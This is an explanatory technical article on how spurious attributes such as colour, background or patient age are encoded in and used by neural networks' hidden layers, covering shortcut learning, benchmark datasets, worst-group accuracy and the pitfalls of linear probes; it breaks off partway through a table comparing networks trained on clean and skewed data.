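# Detecting and Removing Spurious Attributes in the Hidden Layers of Neural Networks

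## What it means for a hidden layer to carry a spurious attribute

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as the name of a digit, through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The vector of numbers that a layer outputs for one input is its activation vector, h. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and nobody specifies what their activations should represent. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels in a set of examples. The hidden activations come to hold information that helps predict those labels, as well as a lot of information that doesn't.

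For many purposes it is enough to split the network into a feature extractor, which computes h, and a classifier, often only the last layer, which computes the answer from h. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) uses this split and also a finer one into six blocks of layers. Wherever the network is split, the later layers receive only h. If h contains information about the colour of a digit, the answer can depend on colour.

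That matters when colour is a spurious attribute, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. A core feature, such as the digit's shape, is relevant to the label and still predicts it when the spurious correlation breaks. A common example is a classifier of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by separating green landscapes from beige ones, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Such a rule is a shortcut, defined in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) as one that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions.

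Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but machine learning researchers seldom use that definition. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Most objected to a correlation on one of four grounds: it was irrelevant to the task, it would not generalise, a human would not use it, or its use was socially harmful. Bell and Wang cite a pneumonia classifier that had learned to detect the metal token that radiology technicians place at the corner of a chest X-ray, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. All four objections apply to the token, but only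 some may apply to other attributes, such as a patient's age.

### The running example

As an example, a dataset contains images of handwritten digits from two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each image is either red (a = +1) or green (a = −1). The two classes are equally common, as are the two colours. In 90% of the training images, the colour matches the class (a = y). The other 10% are bias-conflicting examples, in which the pairing is reversed (a = −y).

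| Class y | Colour a | Share of training images | Answer of a colour-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | right |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | wrong |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | wrong |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | right |

Since y and a each have mean zero and variance one, their correlation is the mean of the product ya, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A classifier that uses only colour scores 90% on such data, 50% on randomly recoloured test images, and 0% on bias-conflicting images alone. An ordinary test set, drawn like the training set, would give only the 90% score, which looks respectable.

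### Why training rewards the shortcut

Standard training minimises the average error over the training examples, so it gives little weight to rare groups. Sometimes the spurious attribute is the best available predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately built a digit task with this property. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on shape could exceed 75% accuracy, while colour agreed with the label in 80% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other. A network trained in the standard way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on a test set where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The same kind of network, given greyscale images, scored 73.0% on the test.

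It is more puzzling that training would settle on colour in the running example, where the labels are clean and a network that read shape perfectly would score 100%, against 90% for colour. The usual explanation is that colour is easier to learn, and there is decent evidence for this. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) trained image networks on objects whose shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from the activations. Shape could be decoded much less well, and in some layers less well than before training. The order of preference (colour over shape, shape over texture) matched how easily each feature could be decoded from untrained networks. In separate experiments on strings of bits, an easy feature sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

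LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a small network with one hidden layer. The core feature is the exclusive-or of two input bits, which no weighted sum can compute. A third bit, the spurious attribute, agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of examples. At first the weights on both features grow geometrically, but the initial push to those on the spurious bit is larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of input dimensions. Once these weights dominate, the network correctly classifies the majority group, where the spurious bit agrees with the label, by a wide margin. Those examples then contribute little to further updates, so the training signal for the core feature fades. Accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the bias-conflicting minority, even with enough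 data for the network to learn the exclusive-or if the spurious bit were absent.

The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, which makes the correlation extreme. For constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar provide simulations and an idealised calculation. With λ = 0.1, as in the running example, the core feature stayed suppressed in a run with 100 dimensions. With a weaker correlation, the misclassified minority influenced training enough to shrink the spurious weights, and the network learned the core feature later in training. It also kept the spurious feature, with some neurons carrying the core feature and others the spurious one.

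*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, in a simplified model of training, that the network initially learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature if the correlation is strong enough that βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ. Here βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features in the input. If α is the share of examples in which attribute and label agree, 2α − 1 is their correlation. That correlation is 0.8 in the running example, so the network initially learns colour faster than shape whenever the colour signal is more than 1.25 times as strong as the shape signal.

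Batch size may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) assumes that networks contain separate subnetworks for separate features, and concludes that updates computed on the full dataset favour shortcuts while the noisier updates from small batches favour core features. This seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, in which training in batches still leads to the shortcut. However, their batches are very large, so the updates are not very noisy, which may explain the difference.

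A different account starts from the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a trained network as if it were the shortest description of its training labels. The length of a description has two parts:

total cost = (bits to describe the rule) + N × (bits per example that the rule leaves unexplained)

Here N is the number of training examples. In the running example, a colour rule leaves about 0.47 bits per image unexplained and a perfect shape rule leaves none. If the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), colour gives the shorter total description up to about 2,100 images, and shape does beyond that. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits by estimating the description lengths separately and then training networks on datasets of many sizes. Networks trained on small datasets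 relied on colour, those trained on larger ones relied on shape, and the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, more data does not always prevent reliance on a spurious attribute. When the images also carried a complicated watermark that predicted the label better than shape did, networks switched from shape to the watermark on the largest training sets.

### The datasets and worst-group accuracy

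Colored MNIST, one of a handful of datasets that recur throughout this literature, adds colour to MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. The name covers two different tasks. The version by Arjovsky and colleagues has two colours and two classes (digits 0–4 and 5–9), with the noisy labels and reversed test set described above. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) uses the other version, in which each of the ten digits has its own colour in training, with some random variation around it, and the test images have random colours. Reducing the variation strengthens the correlation between colour and digit. Scores on the two versions are not comparable because guessing yields 50% on the first and 10% on the second.

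Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the spurious attribute is the background, water or land, which matches the bird in 95% of training images. They also defined the standard task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. In that task, the label is blond or non-blond hair and the spurious attribute is sex. Unlike the correlation in Waterbirds, this one was already present in the photographs. The group sizes below are from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

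| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| | landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| | waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| | non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| | blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| | blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

Each combination of label and attribute forms a group, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the network handles worst:

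worst-group accuracy = min over (y, a) of P(prediction = y | y, a)

The colour-only classifier in the running example has a worst-group accuracy of zero, whatever the mix of colours in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image network on each task. Average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively. On the training images, the same networks were at least 99.9% accurate in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but this accuracy only partly carried over to new images from the worst group.

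Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure, but small differences in it mean little when the group is small. With 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, chance alone can move a score near 41% by three or four points either way. The measure also assumes that the make-up of each group stays fixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority groups at test time, in Waterbirds by altering the mix of species. Most existing methods performed worse, and one that had scored slightly higher on the original data fell by about 34.7%. The paper also uses a version of Waterbirds that corrects some wrong labels in the original.

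De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the *Bias in Bios* dataset from 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The task is to predict a person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which names the occupation. The spurious attribute is gender, which they inferred from pronouns. They measured the gap in true positive rate, which for surgeons is the share of female surgeons whom the classifier recognises as surgeons minus the same share for male surgeons. Deleting first names and gendered words narrowed the gaps but did not close them. For their neural network, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its proportion of women fell only from 0.82 to 0.74. Cleaning the input is evidently not enough when the remaining words still indicate gender, which is a good reason to look at the hidden layers.

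The medical examples come mostly from chest X-rays. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) uses two public collections, one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one named CheXpert. The labels are findings such as effusion (fluid around the lungs) or an enlarged heart, and the attributes are the patient's age and race.

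### Encoded, used and harmful

"The network has learned colour" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence. A layer encodes colour if someone can predict colour from h better than chance. The network uses colour if changing how h encodes it changes the network's output. That use is harmful if it produces errors or disparities that the people responsible for the system have reason to reject.

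Encoding is the weakest of them. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from h. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained image network. When they trained networks to recognise shape, with colour irrelevant to the task, they could read colour less accurately, but still better than chance. In the running example, a probe could guess the colour correctly 90% of the time even from a layer that held only the digit's class, because class and colour are correlated.

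To show that a network uses an attribute, someone has to change the attribute and check whether the answer changes. In 2020 Shah and colleagues ran such a test on useful features. They joined pairs of images, a 0 or a 1 from MNIST with a car or a truck from the photograph collection CIFAR, so that either half was enough to give the label. Replacing the photograph did not change the networks' predictions, which depended on the digit alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) analyzed the dominant components inside networks on the same task and found that the networks do generally learn the photograph. Both results can hold if the networks encode the photograph, which is the harder half, but it has almost no influence on the answer.

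Whether relying on a spurious attribute is harmful depends on facts outside the network. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious correlation can lower the error on data that resemble the training data, so a user whose data never change may be better off with it. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that people use context too, and treats this reliance as a problem only when the spurious feature alone is enough to trigger a prediction, with no object of that class in the picture. For example, a network may use grass to help identify a distant cow, but it should not classify an empty meadow as a cow.

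Age in diagnosis is the hardest case because it is partly a legitimate cue. Many diseases become more common with age, and age also changes how an X-ray looks, so ignoring it would make a doctor's diagnoses worse. But a network can rely on age too heavily and miss a disease in patients of an unusual age, or it can learn an age pattern found in only one dataset. Li and colleagues cite a study of HIV diagnosis from brain scans in which the patients were significantly older than the healthy controls, so a network could separate the two groups largely by age. To allow for legitimate uses, Brown and colleagues call an attribute's effect a shortcut only if it worsens fairness without considerably improving performance. They leave it to the user to decide what counts as considerable.

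Their experiments show that knowing an attribute is encoded reveals little about whether it does harm. They trained effusion classifiers on two subsets of the NIH data, one with the ages of sick and healthy patients matched and one with an age gap of about 11 years. They compared networks from which a probe could predict age equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Across a decade of patients' age, performance differed by 1.6% in the networks trained on matched data and by 47% in those trained on data with the age gap. In a skin-disease classifier, varying the amount of age information in the layer did not systematically change the disparity between age groups, although age was strongly encoded, closely correlated with acne, and accompanied by much worse detection of acne in older patients. An age shortcut was therefore probably not the main cause of the disparity. Acne may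 look different on older skin, or the labels may be poorer. For effusion, on the full NIH data, reducing the age information made the classifier slightly fairer but worse at finding effusions.

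## Reading an attribute from a layer with a probe

To train a probe, a researcher first freezes the network's weights. Otherwise, training the probe might itself put the attribute into the layer, and high accuracy would not be evidence about the original network. The researcher then runs inputs with a known attribute, such as digits of known colour, through the network and records h for each one. The researcher trains the probe on some of these vectors and measures its accuracy on the rest.

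A linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. In the running example, the probe answers red (a = +1) if the score is positive and green (a = −1) if it is negative. Training usually minimises the logistic loss over n examples:

L(w, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−aᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)))

An image with a score of zero adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the sum. Its contribution shrinks towards zero as the score moves in the right direction, and grows roughly in proportion to the score's size as the score moves in the wrong direction.

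The held-out test is essential because h often contains far more numbers than there are training examples. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, each on 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every probe classified all of its training images correctly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%. When a probe can separate its training data perfectly, scaling up w always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction is meaningful.

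### Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers of its own, so it can detect patterns that no weighted sum can, such as the exclusive-or of two activations. This is useful because the later layers of the network are usually nonlinear too and could use the same patterns. But the probe may compute the attribute itself instead of reading it from the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a layer preserves all the information in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Such a probe could find colour in h just as it could in the pixels. For this reason, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses only linear probes to detect errors in language models' reasoning. A linear probe succeeds only if a single direction in activation space separates the two classes.

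Hewitt and Liang measured the danger with control tasks. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by identifying the word from h and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

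| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 on the random ones, so its advantage on the real tags may be due to memorisation. Shrinking its hidden layer, penalising large weights or training on fewer sentences increased selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular remedy, did not reliably do so. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words were easier to identify from the first layer.

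Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a fixed random label, so a probe can memorise the labels in training and apply them to the same words in testing. If each input had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on held-out inputs, however well it memorised the training set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task only as random labels assigned to inputs, without mentioning that repeated words keep the same label. An equivalent for Waterbirds might give each species of bird a random "background" label.

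*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that control tasks, which use random tags, are unnaturally simple. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe just memorises a list of words and their tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where the control task seemed misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that success on random tags may come partly from the activations, not from the probe alone.

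*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations, rather than by accuracy. This count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that has to memorise its answers scores badly even if it is accurate. The measure also reduces the need to tune the probe's size by hand.

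A linear probe gives better evidence than a nonlinear one that a layer holds a spurious attribute, such as colour, in an accessible form. To claim that a layer does not encode colour, researchers need nonlinear probes as well, because a linear probe can miss it.

### Constant guesses and untrained networks

A probe's accuracy means little until it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the attribute's most common value. For example, 94% of the blond people in CelebA's training images are women, so a probe for sex would be 94% accurate on them if it always output "woman", even if the layer contained no information about sex. Researchers avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers from each class, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did, or by averaging the accuracies on the separate classes. They can also use AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a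 higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. A constant guess has an AUROC of 50%, whatever the class sizes.

A probe can beat a constant guess and still reveal nothing about what the network learned in training, because a network with random weights also preserves a lot of information about its input. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, as *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) did for a network that generates candidate drug molecules. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. For every other property, its score on the untrained network was either higher or at most 0.036 lower. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had clearly changed it, but these probes did not detect the change.

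*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found much the same in networks pretrained on recordings of brain activity. Untrained copies matched or beat three of six pretrained networks at recognising sleep stages, and three of six at recognising emotions. On a third task, pretraining helped five of six models by 0.032 to 0.065. That is not much more than the average difference of 0.030 between two untrained copies of the same model with different random initialisations, and that difference was as large as 0.115 in one case. A careful comparison therefore needs more than one untrained copy.

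If a probe can read an attribute from an untrained network, its success on the trained network doesn't show that training created the encoding. Hermann and Lampinen, for example, could read colour perfectly from an untrained network. A trained network can still base its answers on colour information that was there before training.

### When the probe reads the label

A probe can also predict a spurious attribute by reading the label from the layer. In the running example, a "colour" probe that reads only shape scores 90%, far above the 50% of a constant guess. On balanced data, where half of each digit class is red and half is green, it scores 50%. Within one digit class, it gives the same answer for every image, so it is right about one colour and wrong about the other, and scores 50% if the two colours count equally. Its raw accuracy within the class would still be 90%, but a constant guess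 could score the same, because 90% of the images in each class have the same colour.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, produced this false alarm in a language model. The task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained the model only on examples without these words, so that it had no reason to use them. A probe for negation scored about 50% when label and attribute were uncorrelated in the probing data. The score rose as they strengthened the correlation, although the model had not changed. In a separate experiment on artificial sentences, where the layer did encode the attribute, the probe scored about 94.5% on uncorrelated data and even higher on correlated data.

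If balancing the data is impractical, researchers can shuffle the attribute within each class and train a second probe on the shuffled values. In the running example, a red 3 might swap colour labels with a green 3. The shuffled colours still match the class 90% of the time but no longer describe the individual images. A probe that reads only shape scores 90% on both the real and the shuffled colours. A probe that reads colour perfectly scores 100% on the real colours, but no probe can be expected to beat 90% on the shuffled ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for a different confounder, the position of an activation vector in a language model's chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether transplanting the vector will succeed, and success is more common at early positions. All 50 of its main probes beat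 their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they use more information than position alone.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses another simple check, testing each probe on the labels of other concepts. On balanced data, a good colour probe should be no better than chance at telling digit classes apart, while the probe that reads only shape would separate them perfectly.

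Balancing colour against the label does not rule out other correlated properties. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-lesion classifier on images without the outline of a microscope lens. They then added the outline to some of the test images and increased its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's importance score for the outline rose to as much as 12% of the total for all the properties examined. They repeated the test with a network that relied on the outline, adding a timestamp that was absent from its training images. The probe's score for the timestamp also rose as the timestamp became more correlated with the outline, even though a timestamp is not a label.

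The alternative method divides the variance of a layer's activations among the listed properties, the label and an unexplained remainder. When properties overlap, it assigns the variance they share to the strongest contributor. In both tests, it gave the irrelevant artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. On simulated images with known answers, its error at the last hidden layer was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.39 for the best competing method. However, the rule for shared variance can deny a weaker property credit for information that the layer does carry. The method also depends on someone listing the right properties.

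Balancing can leave very little data. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so a probing set with four equal groups can contain at most 224 of its training images. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a common image network, outputs 2,048 numbers per image. With so many numbers and so few images, a probe can fit its training set perfectly in many ways, and the results depend on which fit training produces.

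### Why a perfect score does not guarantee a clean probe

One might expect a probe to ignore shape if colour alone gives perfect accuracy. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can fail for a maximum-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Their lemma assumes that h is centred on zero and consists of two separate parts, one with the features of the label and one with the features of the attribute. It also assumes that

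- the attribute's features alone separate its two values perfectly, so a clean probe could use nothing else, and
- among the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary, the label's features also separate the attribute's two values.

The lemma states that the maximum-margin probe then gives non-zero weight to the label's features.

Suppose h has two coordinates, shape and colour. Images whose colour matches their class lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and conflicting images lie at (1, −3) and (−1, 3). The sign of the second coordinate always gives the colour, so a clean probe with weights (0, 1) makes no mistakes. But the probe with the largest margin has weights (0.5, 0.5).

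| Image | (shape, colour) | Distance from boundary, weights (0, 1) | Distance from boundary, weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, red | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Matching, green | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Conflicting, green | (1, −3) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Conflicting, red | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 |

The proof starts with the clean probe and tilts it slightly towards the label's features. In the example, tilting by an angle θ changes the weights to (sin θ, cos θ). The distance from the boundary to a matching image becomes cos θ + sin θ, and the distance to a conflicting image becomes 3 cos θ − sin θ. For small angles, the cosine term shrinks by about θ²/2 while the sine term grows by about θ, so the nearest images move further away. A tilt of 10 degrees increases their distance from 1 to 1.16. The conflicting images move closer to the boundary but stay further from it than the matching images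 until 45 degrees, where all four distances are equal. Any further tilt would shrink the margin.

The tilted probe still classifies all four kinds of image correctly, so its accuracy reveals its reliance on shape only on other inputs. For example, a faintly green image at (1, −0.5) gets a score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, so the probe classifies it as red.

Adding more copies of the conflicting images would not help, because the maximum margin depends on where the nearest images lie, not on how many there are. If the conflicting images lay at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), they would be as close to the clean boundary as the matching ones. Shape would then no longer separate the colours among the nearest images, so the maximum-margin probe would use colour alone. Kumar and colleagues proved that when the attribute has only one feature, as here, the probe uses the label's features if and only if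 those features separate the attribute's values among the nearest examples. Training within one digit class also solves the problem in this example, because shape is then constant, so the probe cannot use it.

The lemma applies, at least approximately, to many ordinary probes. When a linear probe can separate the data, logistic regression trained by plain gradient descent without a penalty on the weights tends towards the maximum-margin direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that Adam, another popular training algorithm, gives noticeably different solutions, and penalties or early stopping can also change the result.

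Kumar and colleagues did not rely on the maximum margin in their experiments. They measured how far ordinary probes depended on the label with a spuriousness score:

score = |1 − (accuracy on bias-conflicting examples) / (accuracy of a clean probe on the same examples)|

The clean probe comes from training within a single value of the label. The score rose as the correlation between attribute and label was strengthened. A probe that reads only shape gets every conflicting image in the running example wrong and scores 1. But the score is still based on accuracy, so the tilted probe above would get a perfect 0. That flaw matters when someone uses a probe's weights to remove the attribute, because the removal can also damage the label's features.

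### Accurate probes for the wrong features

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied how common the problem is in a real image network, ResNet-50. Researchers who try to explain such networks often treat a probe's weight vector as the direction that represents a concept. To test this assumption, they trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" and ran it on more images without horses until it had wrongly flagged 50. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses, so its training data contained no horses.

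Across the 148 concepts, these deliberately wrong probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The weight vectors of a concept's two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. The probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the similarity between a concept's two probes results from the method, because the second probe learns from images that the first one selected. Some false positives may also share real parts with the object, as a truck shares wheels with a car.

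A test with new backgrounds is more direct. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random one, and the average accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, barely above chance. Part of the fall may be because the altered images were unlike those the network was trained on. But the accuracy of probes trained to mark the object's location in the image fell only from 63% to 59%. Giving these probes the same weights at every position in the image raised their accuracy to 73% on the original backgrounds and 61% on the new ones, the highest score there of any method.

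Because a probe is linear, multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products at each position also gives a map of where in the image its evidence comes from. For ordinary probes, only 16% of the positive evidence fell inside the outline of the object. The "building" probes often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky. The probes still captured something of their concepts, since moving activations in the "dog" direction raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes.

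### Combining several checks

An audit can combine several methods, since each has its own weaknesses. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) puts more than 20 into one software package for medical images. Besides probes, it includes clustering, tests for differences between groups in individual activations, and measures of unequal predictions. The package checks for conditional leakage, meaning that h provides information about the attribute beyond what the label provides. This is written as I(h; a | y) > 0, where I is mutual information.

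Cajas and colleagues first tried 12 of the methods on artificial activations that contained no information about the attribute. Three of them gave a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated false alarms but made the audit less sensitive. When some activations differed between the groups by 0.2 standard deviations, this rule missed the attribute because only five methods flagged it, including the three that had always given false alarms. The rule detected the attribute when the difference was 0.5 standard deviations.

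Cajas and colleagues then audited networks on chest X-rays from the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR collections. Probes flagged patients' sex in six of seven networks on CheXpert and three of four on MIMIC-CXR, but never flagged age or race. Several other methods flagged all three attributes. The researchers conclude that race is present in a weaker, more distributed or nonlinear form, and that an audit based on linear probes would miss it.

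That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Of the ten methods left after excluding the three unreliable ones, only three or four flagged race on CheXpert, and two or three did on MIMIC-CXR. One of these, a frequency-based test, gave false alarms every time on artificial activations with 512 dimensions, and the medical network RAD-DINO has 768. Without that test, the only evidence of race in RAD-DINO on MIMIC-CXR comes from clustering.

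The audit also compared patients with the same diagnosis, which is like probing within one digit class. In CheXpert, an average of 3.6 of the ten more reliable methods still flagged sex and 3.3 flagged race, so differences in diagnosis probably do not explain the whole signal. However, among CheXpert patients with no finding, only one method flagged sex, and it was one of the three that always raise an alarm.

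If a probe beats a constant guess on new inputs with the same label, h carries information associated with the attribute beyond what the label reveals. To show that this information is about colour itself, the test must also balance or vary other features likely to accompany colour. The result is a lower bound, since a better probe might extract more information, and it applies only to the population the inputs came from. If probes do clearly better on the trained network than on several untrained copies, training made the attribute easier to read. These results do not show whether the network uses the attribute.

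## Which layers carry the attribute

To compare layers, researchers train a separate probe on each one and plot accuracy against depth. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes this sweep as one of two usual ways to choose a layer for study, the other being a rule of thumb. The shape of the curve depends on the property being probed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites an early example in which Alain and Bengio found that classes became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers of image networks.

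Hermann and Lampinen, however, found that properties the task did not need became harder to read with depth. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, to classify the colour, shape or texture of an object while the other two varied independently. They then probed the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it, using images in which the three properties were uncorrelated. The property that the network had learned to classify was easy to read from all three layers.

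Training partly suppressed the irrelevant properties, which were harder to read from the same layer after training than before. But this may not fully explain why probe accuracy fell with depth, because it also fell in an untrained AlexNet, which had not learned to filter anything. Layer size may be one reason. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed the fully connected layers to 29 units each, so a probe had far fewer numbers to work with there than in the convolutional layer.

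When networks learned to classify images by one property and a second property matched it in some of the images, the second was generally no easier to read than in an untrained network. It became slightly easier to read only when the match reached 90%. In separate networks trained on strings of bits, the easy feature could be read from the last hidden layer even when it was unrelated to the label, but the hard feature could be read reliably only when the network used it.

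### Why the curve does not show which layer causes errors

A layer cannot add information about the input beyond what it receives, so if a linear probe for colour improves with depth, the network has made colour easier to read. If the probe gets worse, the network may have discarded colour or only rearranged it into a form that the probe cannot read. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) warns of a similar problem when comparing models, because a linear probe's results depend on both how much information a model represents and how linearly that information is arranged.

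Many networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that a layer can score well only because these connections preserve information from many layers earlier, so it selects the layer where the average probe score for positive examples rises most steeply. This rise is a better guide than the score itself to where a readable direction forms, but it does not show whether later layers use that direction.

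Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, is an extreme case. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe given all 4,096 activations could distinguish types of reasoning task equally well at every layer. Changing the activations along a single direction, however, had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to that direction was perfect at layer 5, but it also did well from layer 0 to layer 15. In a second model, BAGEL, probe accuracy varied by layer, but changing the activations along one direction had no effect.

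To find the layers responsible for errors, researchers have to change what particular layers learn and measure the errors that follow.

### Training the same network on clean and skewed data

Tsoy and Konstantinov trained two copies of a network in parallel, one on clean data, in which the spurious attribute is unrelated to the label, and the other on skewed data, in which the attribute nearly always matches the label. They tested both on clean data, where the copy trained on skewed data made more errors. They wanted to find out which parts of the network account for the increase.

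In the simplest version, they split the network only into its feature extractor and classifier. Let E(extractor, classifier) be the error rate on clean test data, with C for a part that learned from clean data and S for one that learned from skewed data. The increase in error is E(S, S) − E(C, C), and there are two ways to split it:

E(S, S) − E(C, C) = [E(S, S) − E(C, S)] + [E(C, S) − E(C, C)]

E(S, S) − E(C, C) = [E(S, S) − E(S, C)] + [E(S, C) − E(C, C)]

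The first bracket in the first line is **spurious-feature encoding**. Both classifiers learned from skewed data, so the difference is due to the extractor. The second bracket is core-feature underutilisation, the harm a skewed classifier does on top of a clean extractor. The first bracket in the second line is spurious-feature amplification by the classifier. The second is **core-feature forgetting**, the error the skewed extractor still causes when the classifier learns from clean data.

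The results on Waterbirds for ResNet-18, a small image network with residual connections, illustrate this. Here the classifier is the last layer. The two middle error rates are calculated from the shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

| Extractor learned from | Classifier learned from | Error on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| clean data | clean data | 2.1% |
| clean data | skewed data | about 2.1% |
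| skewed data | clean data | about 7.5% |
| skewed data | skewed data | 18.2% |

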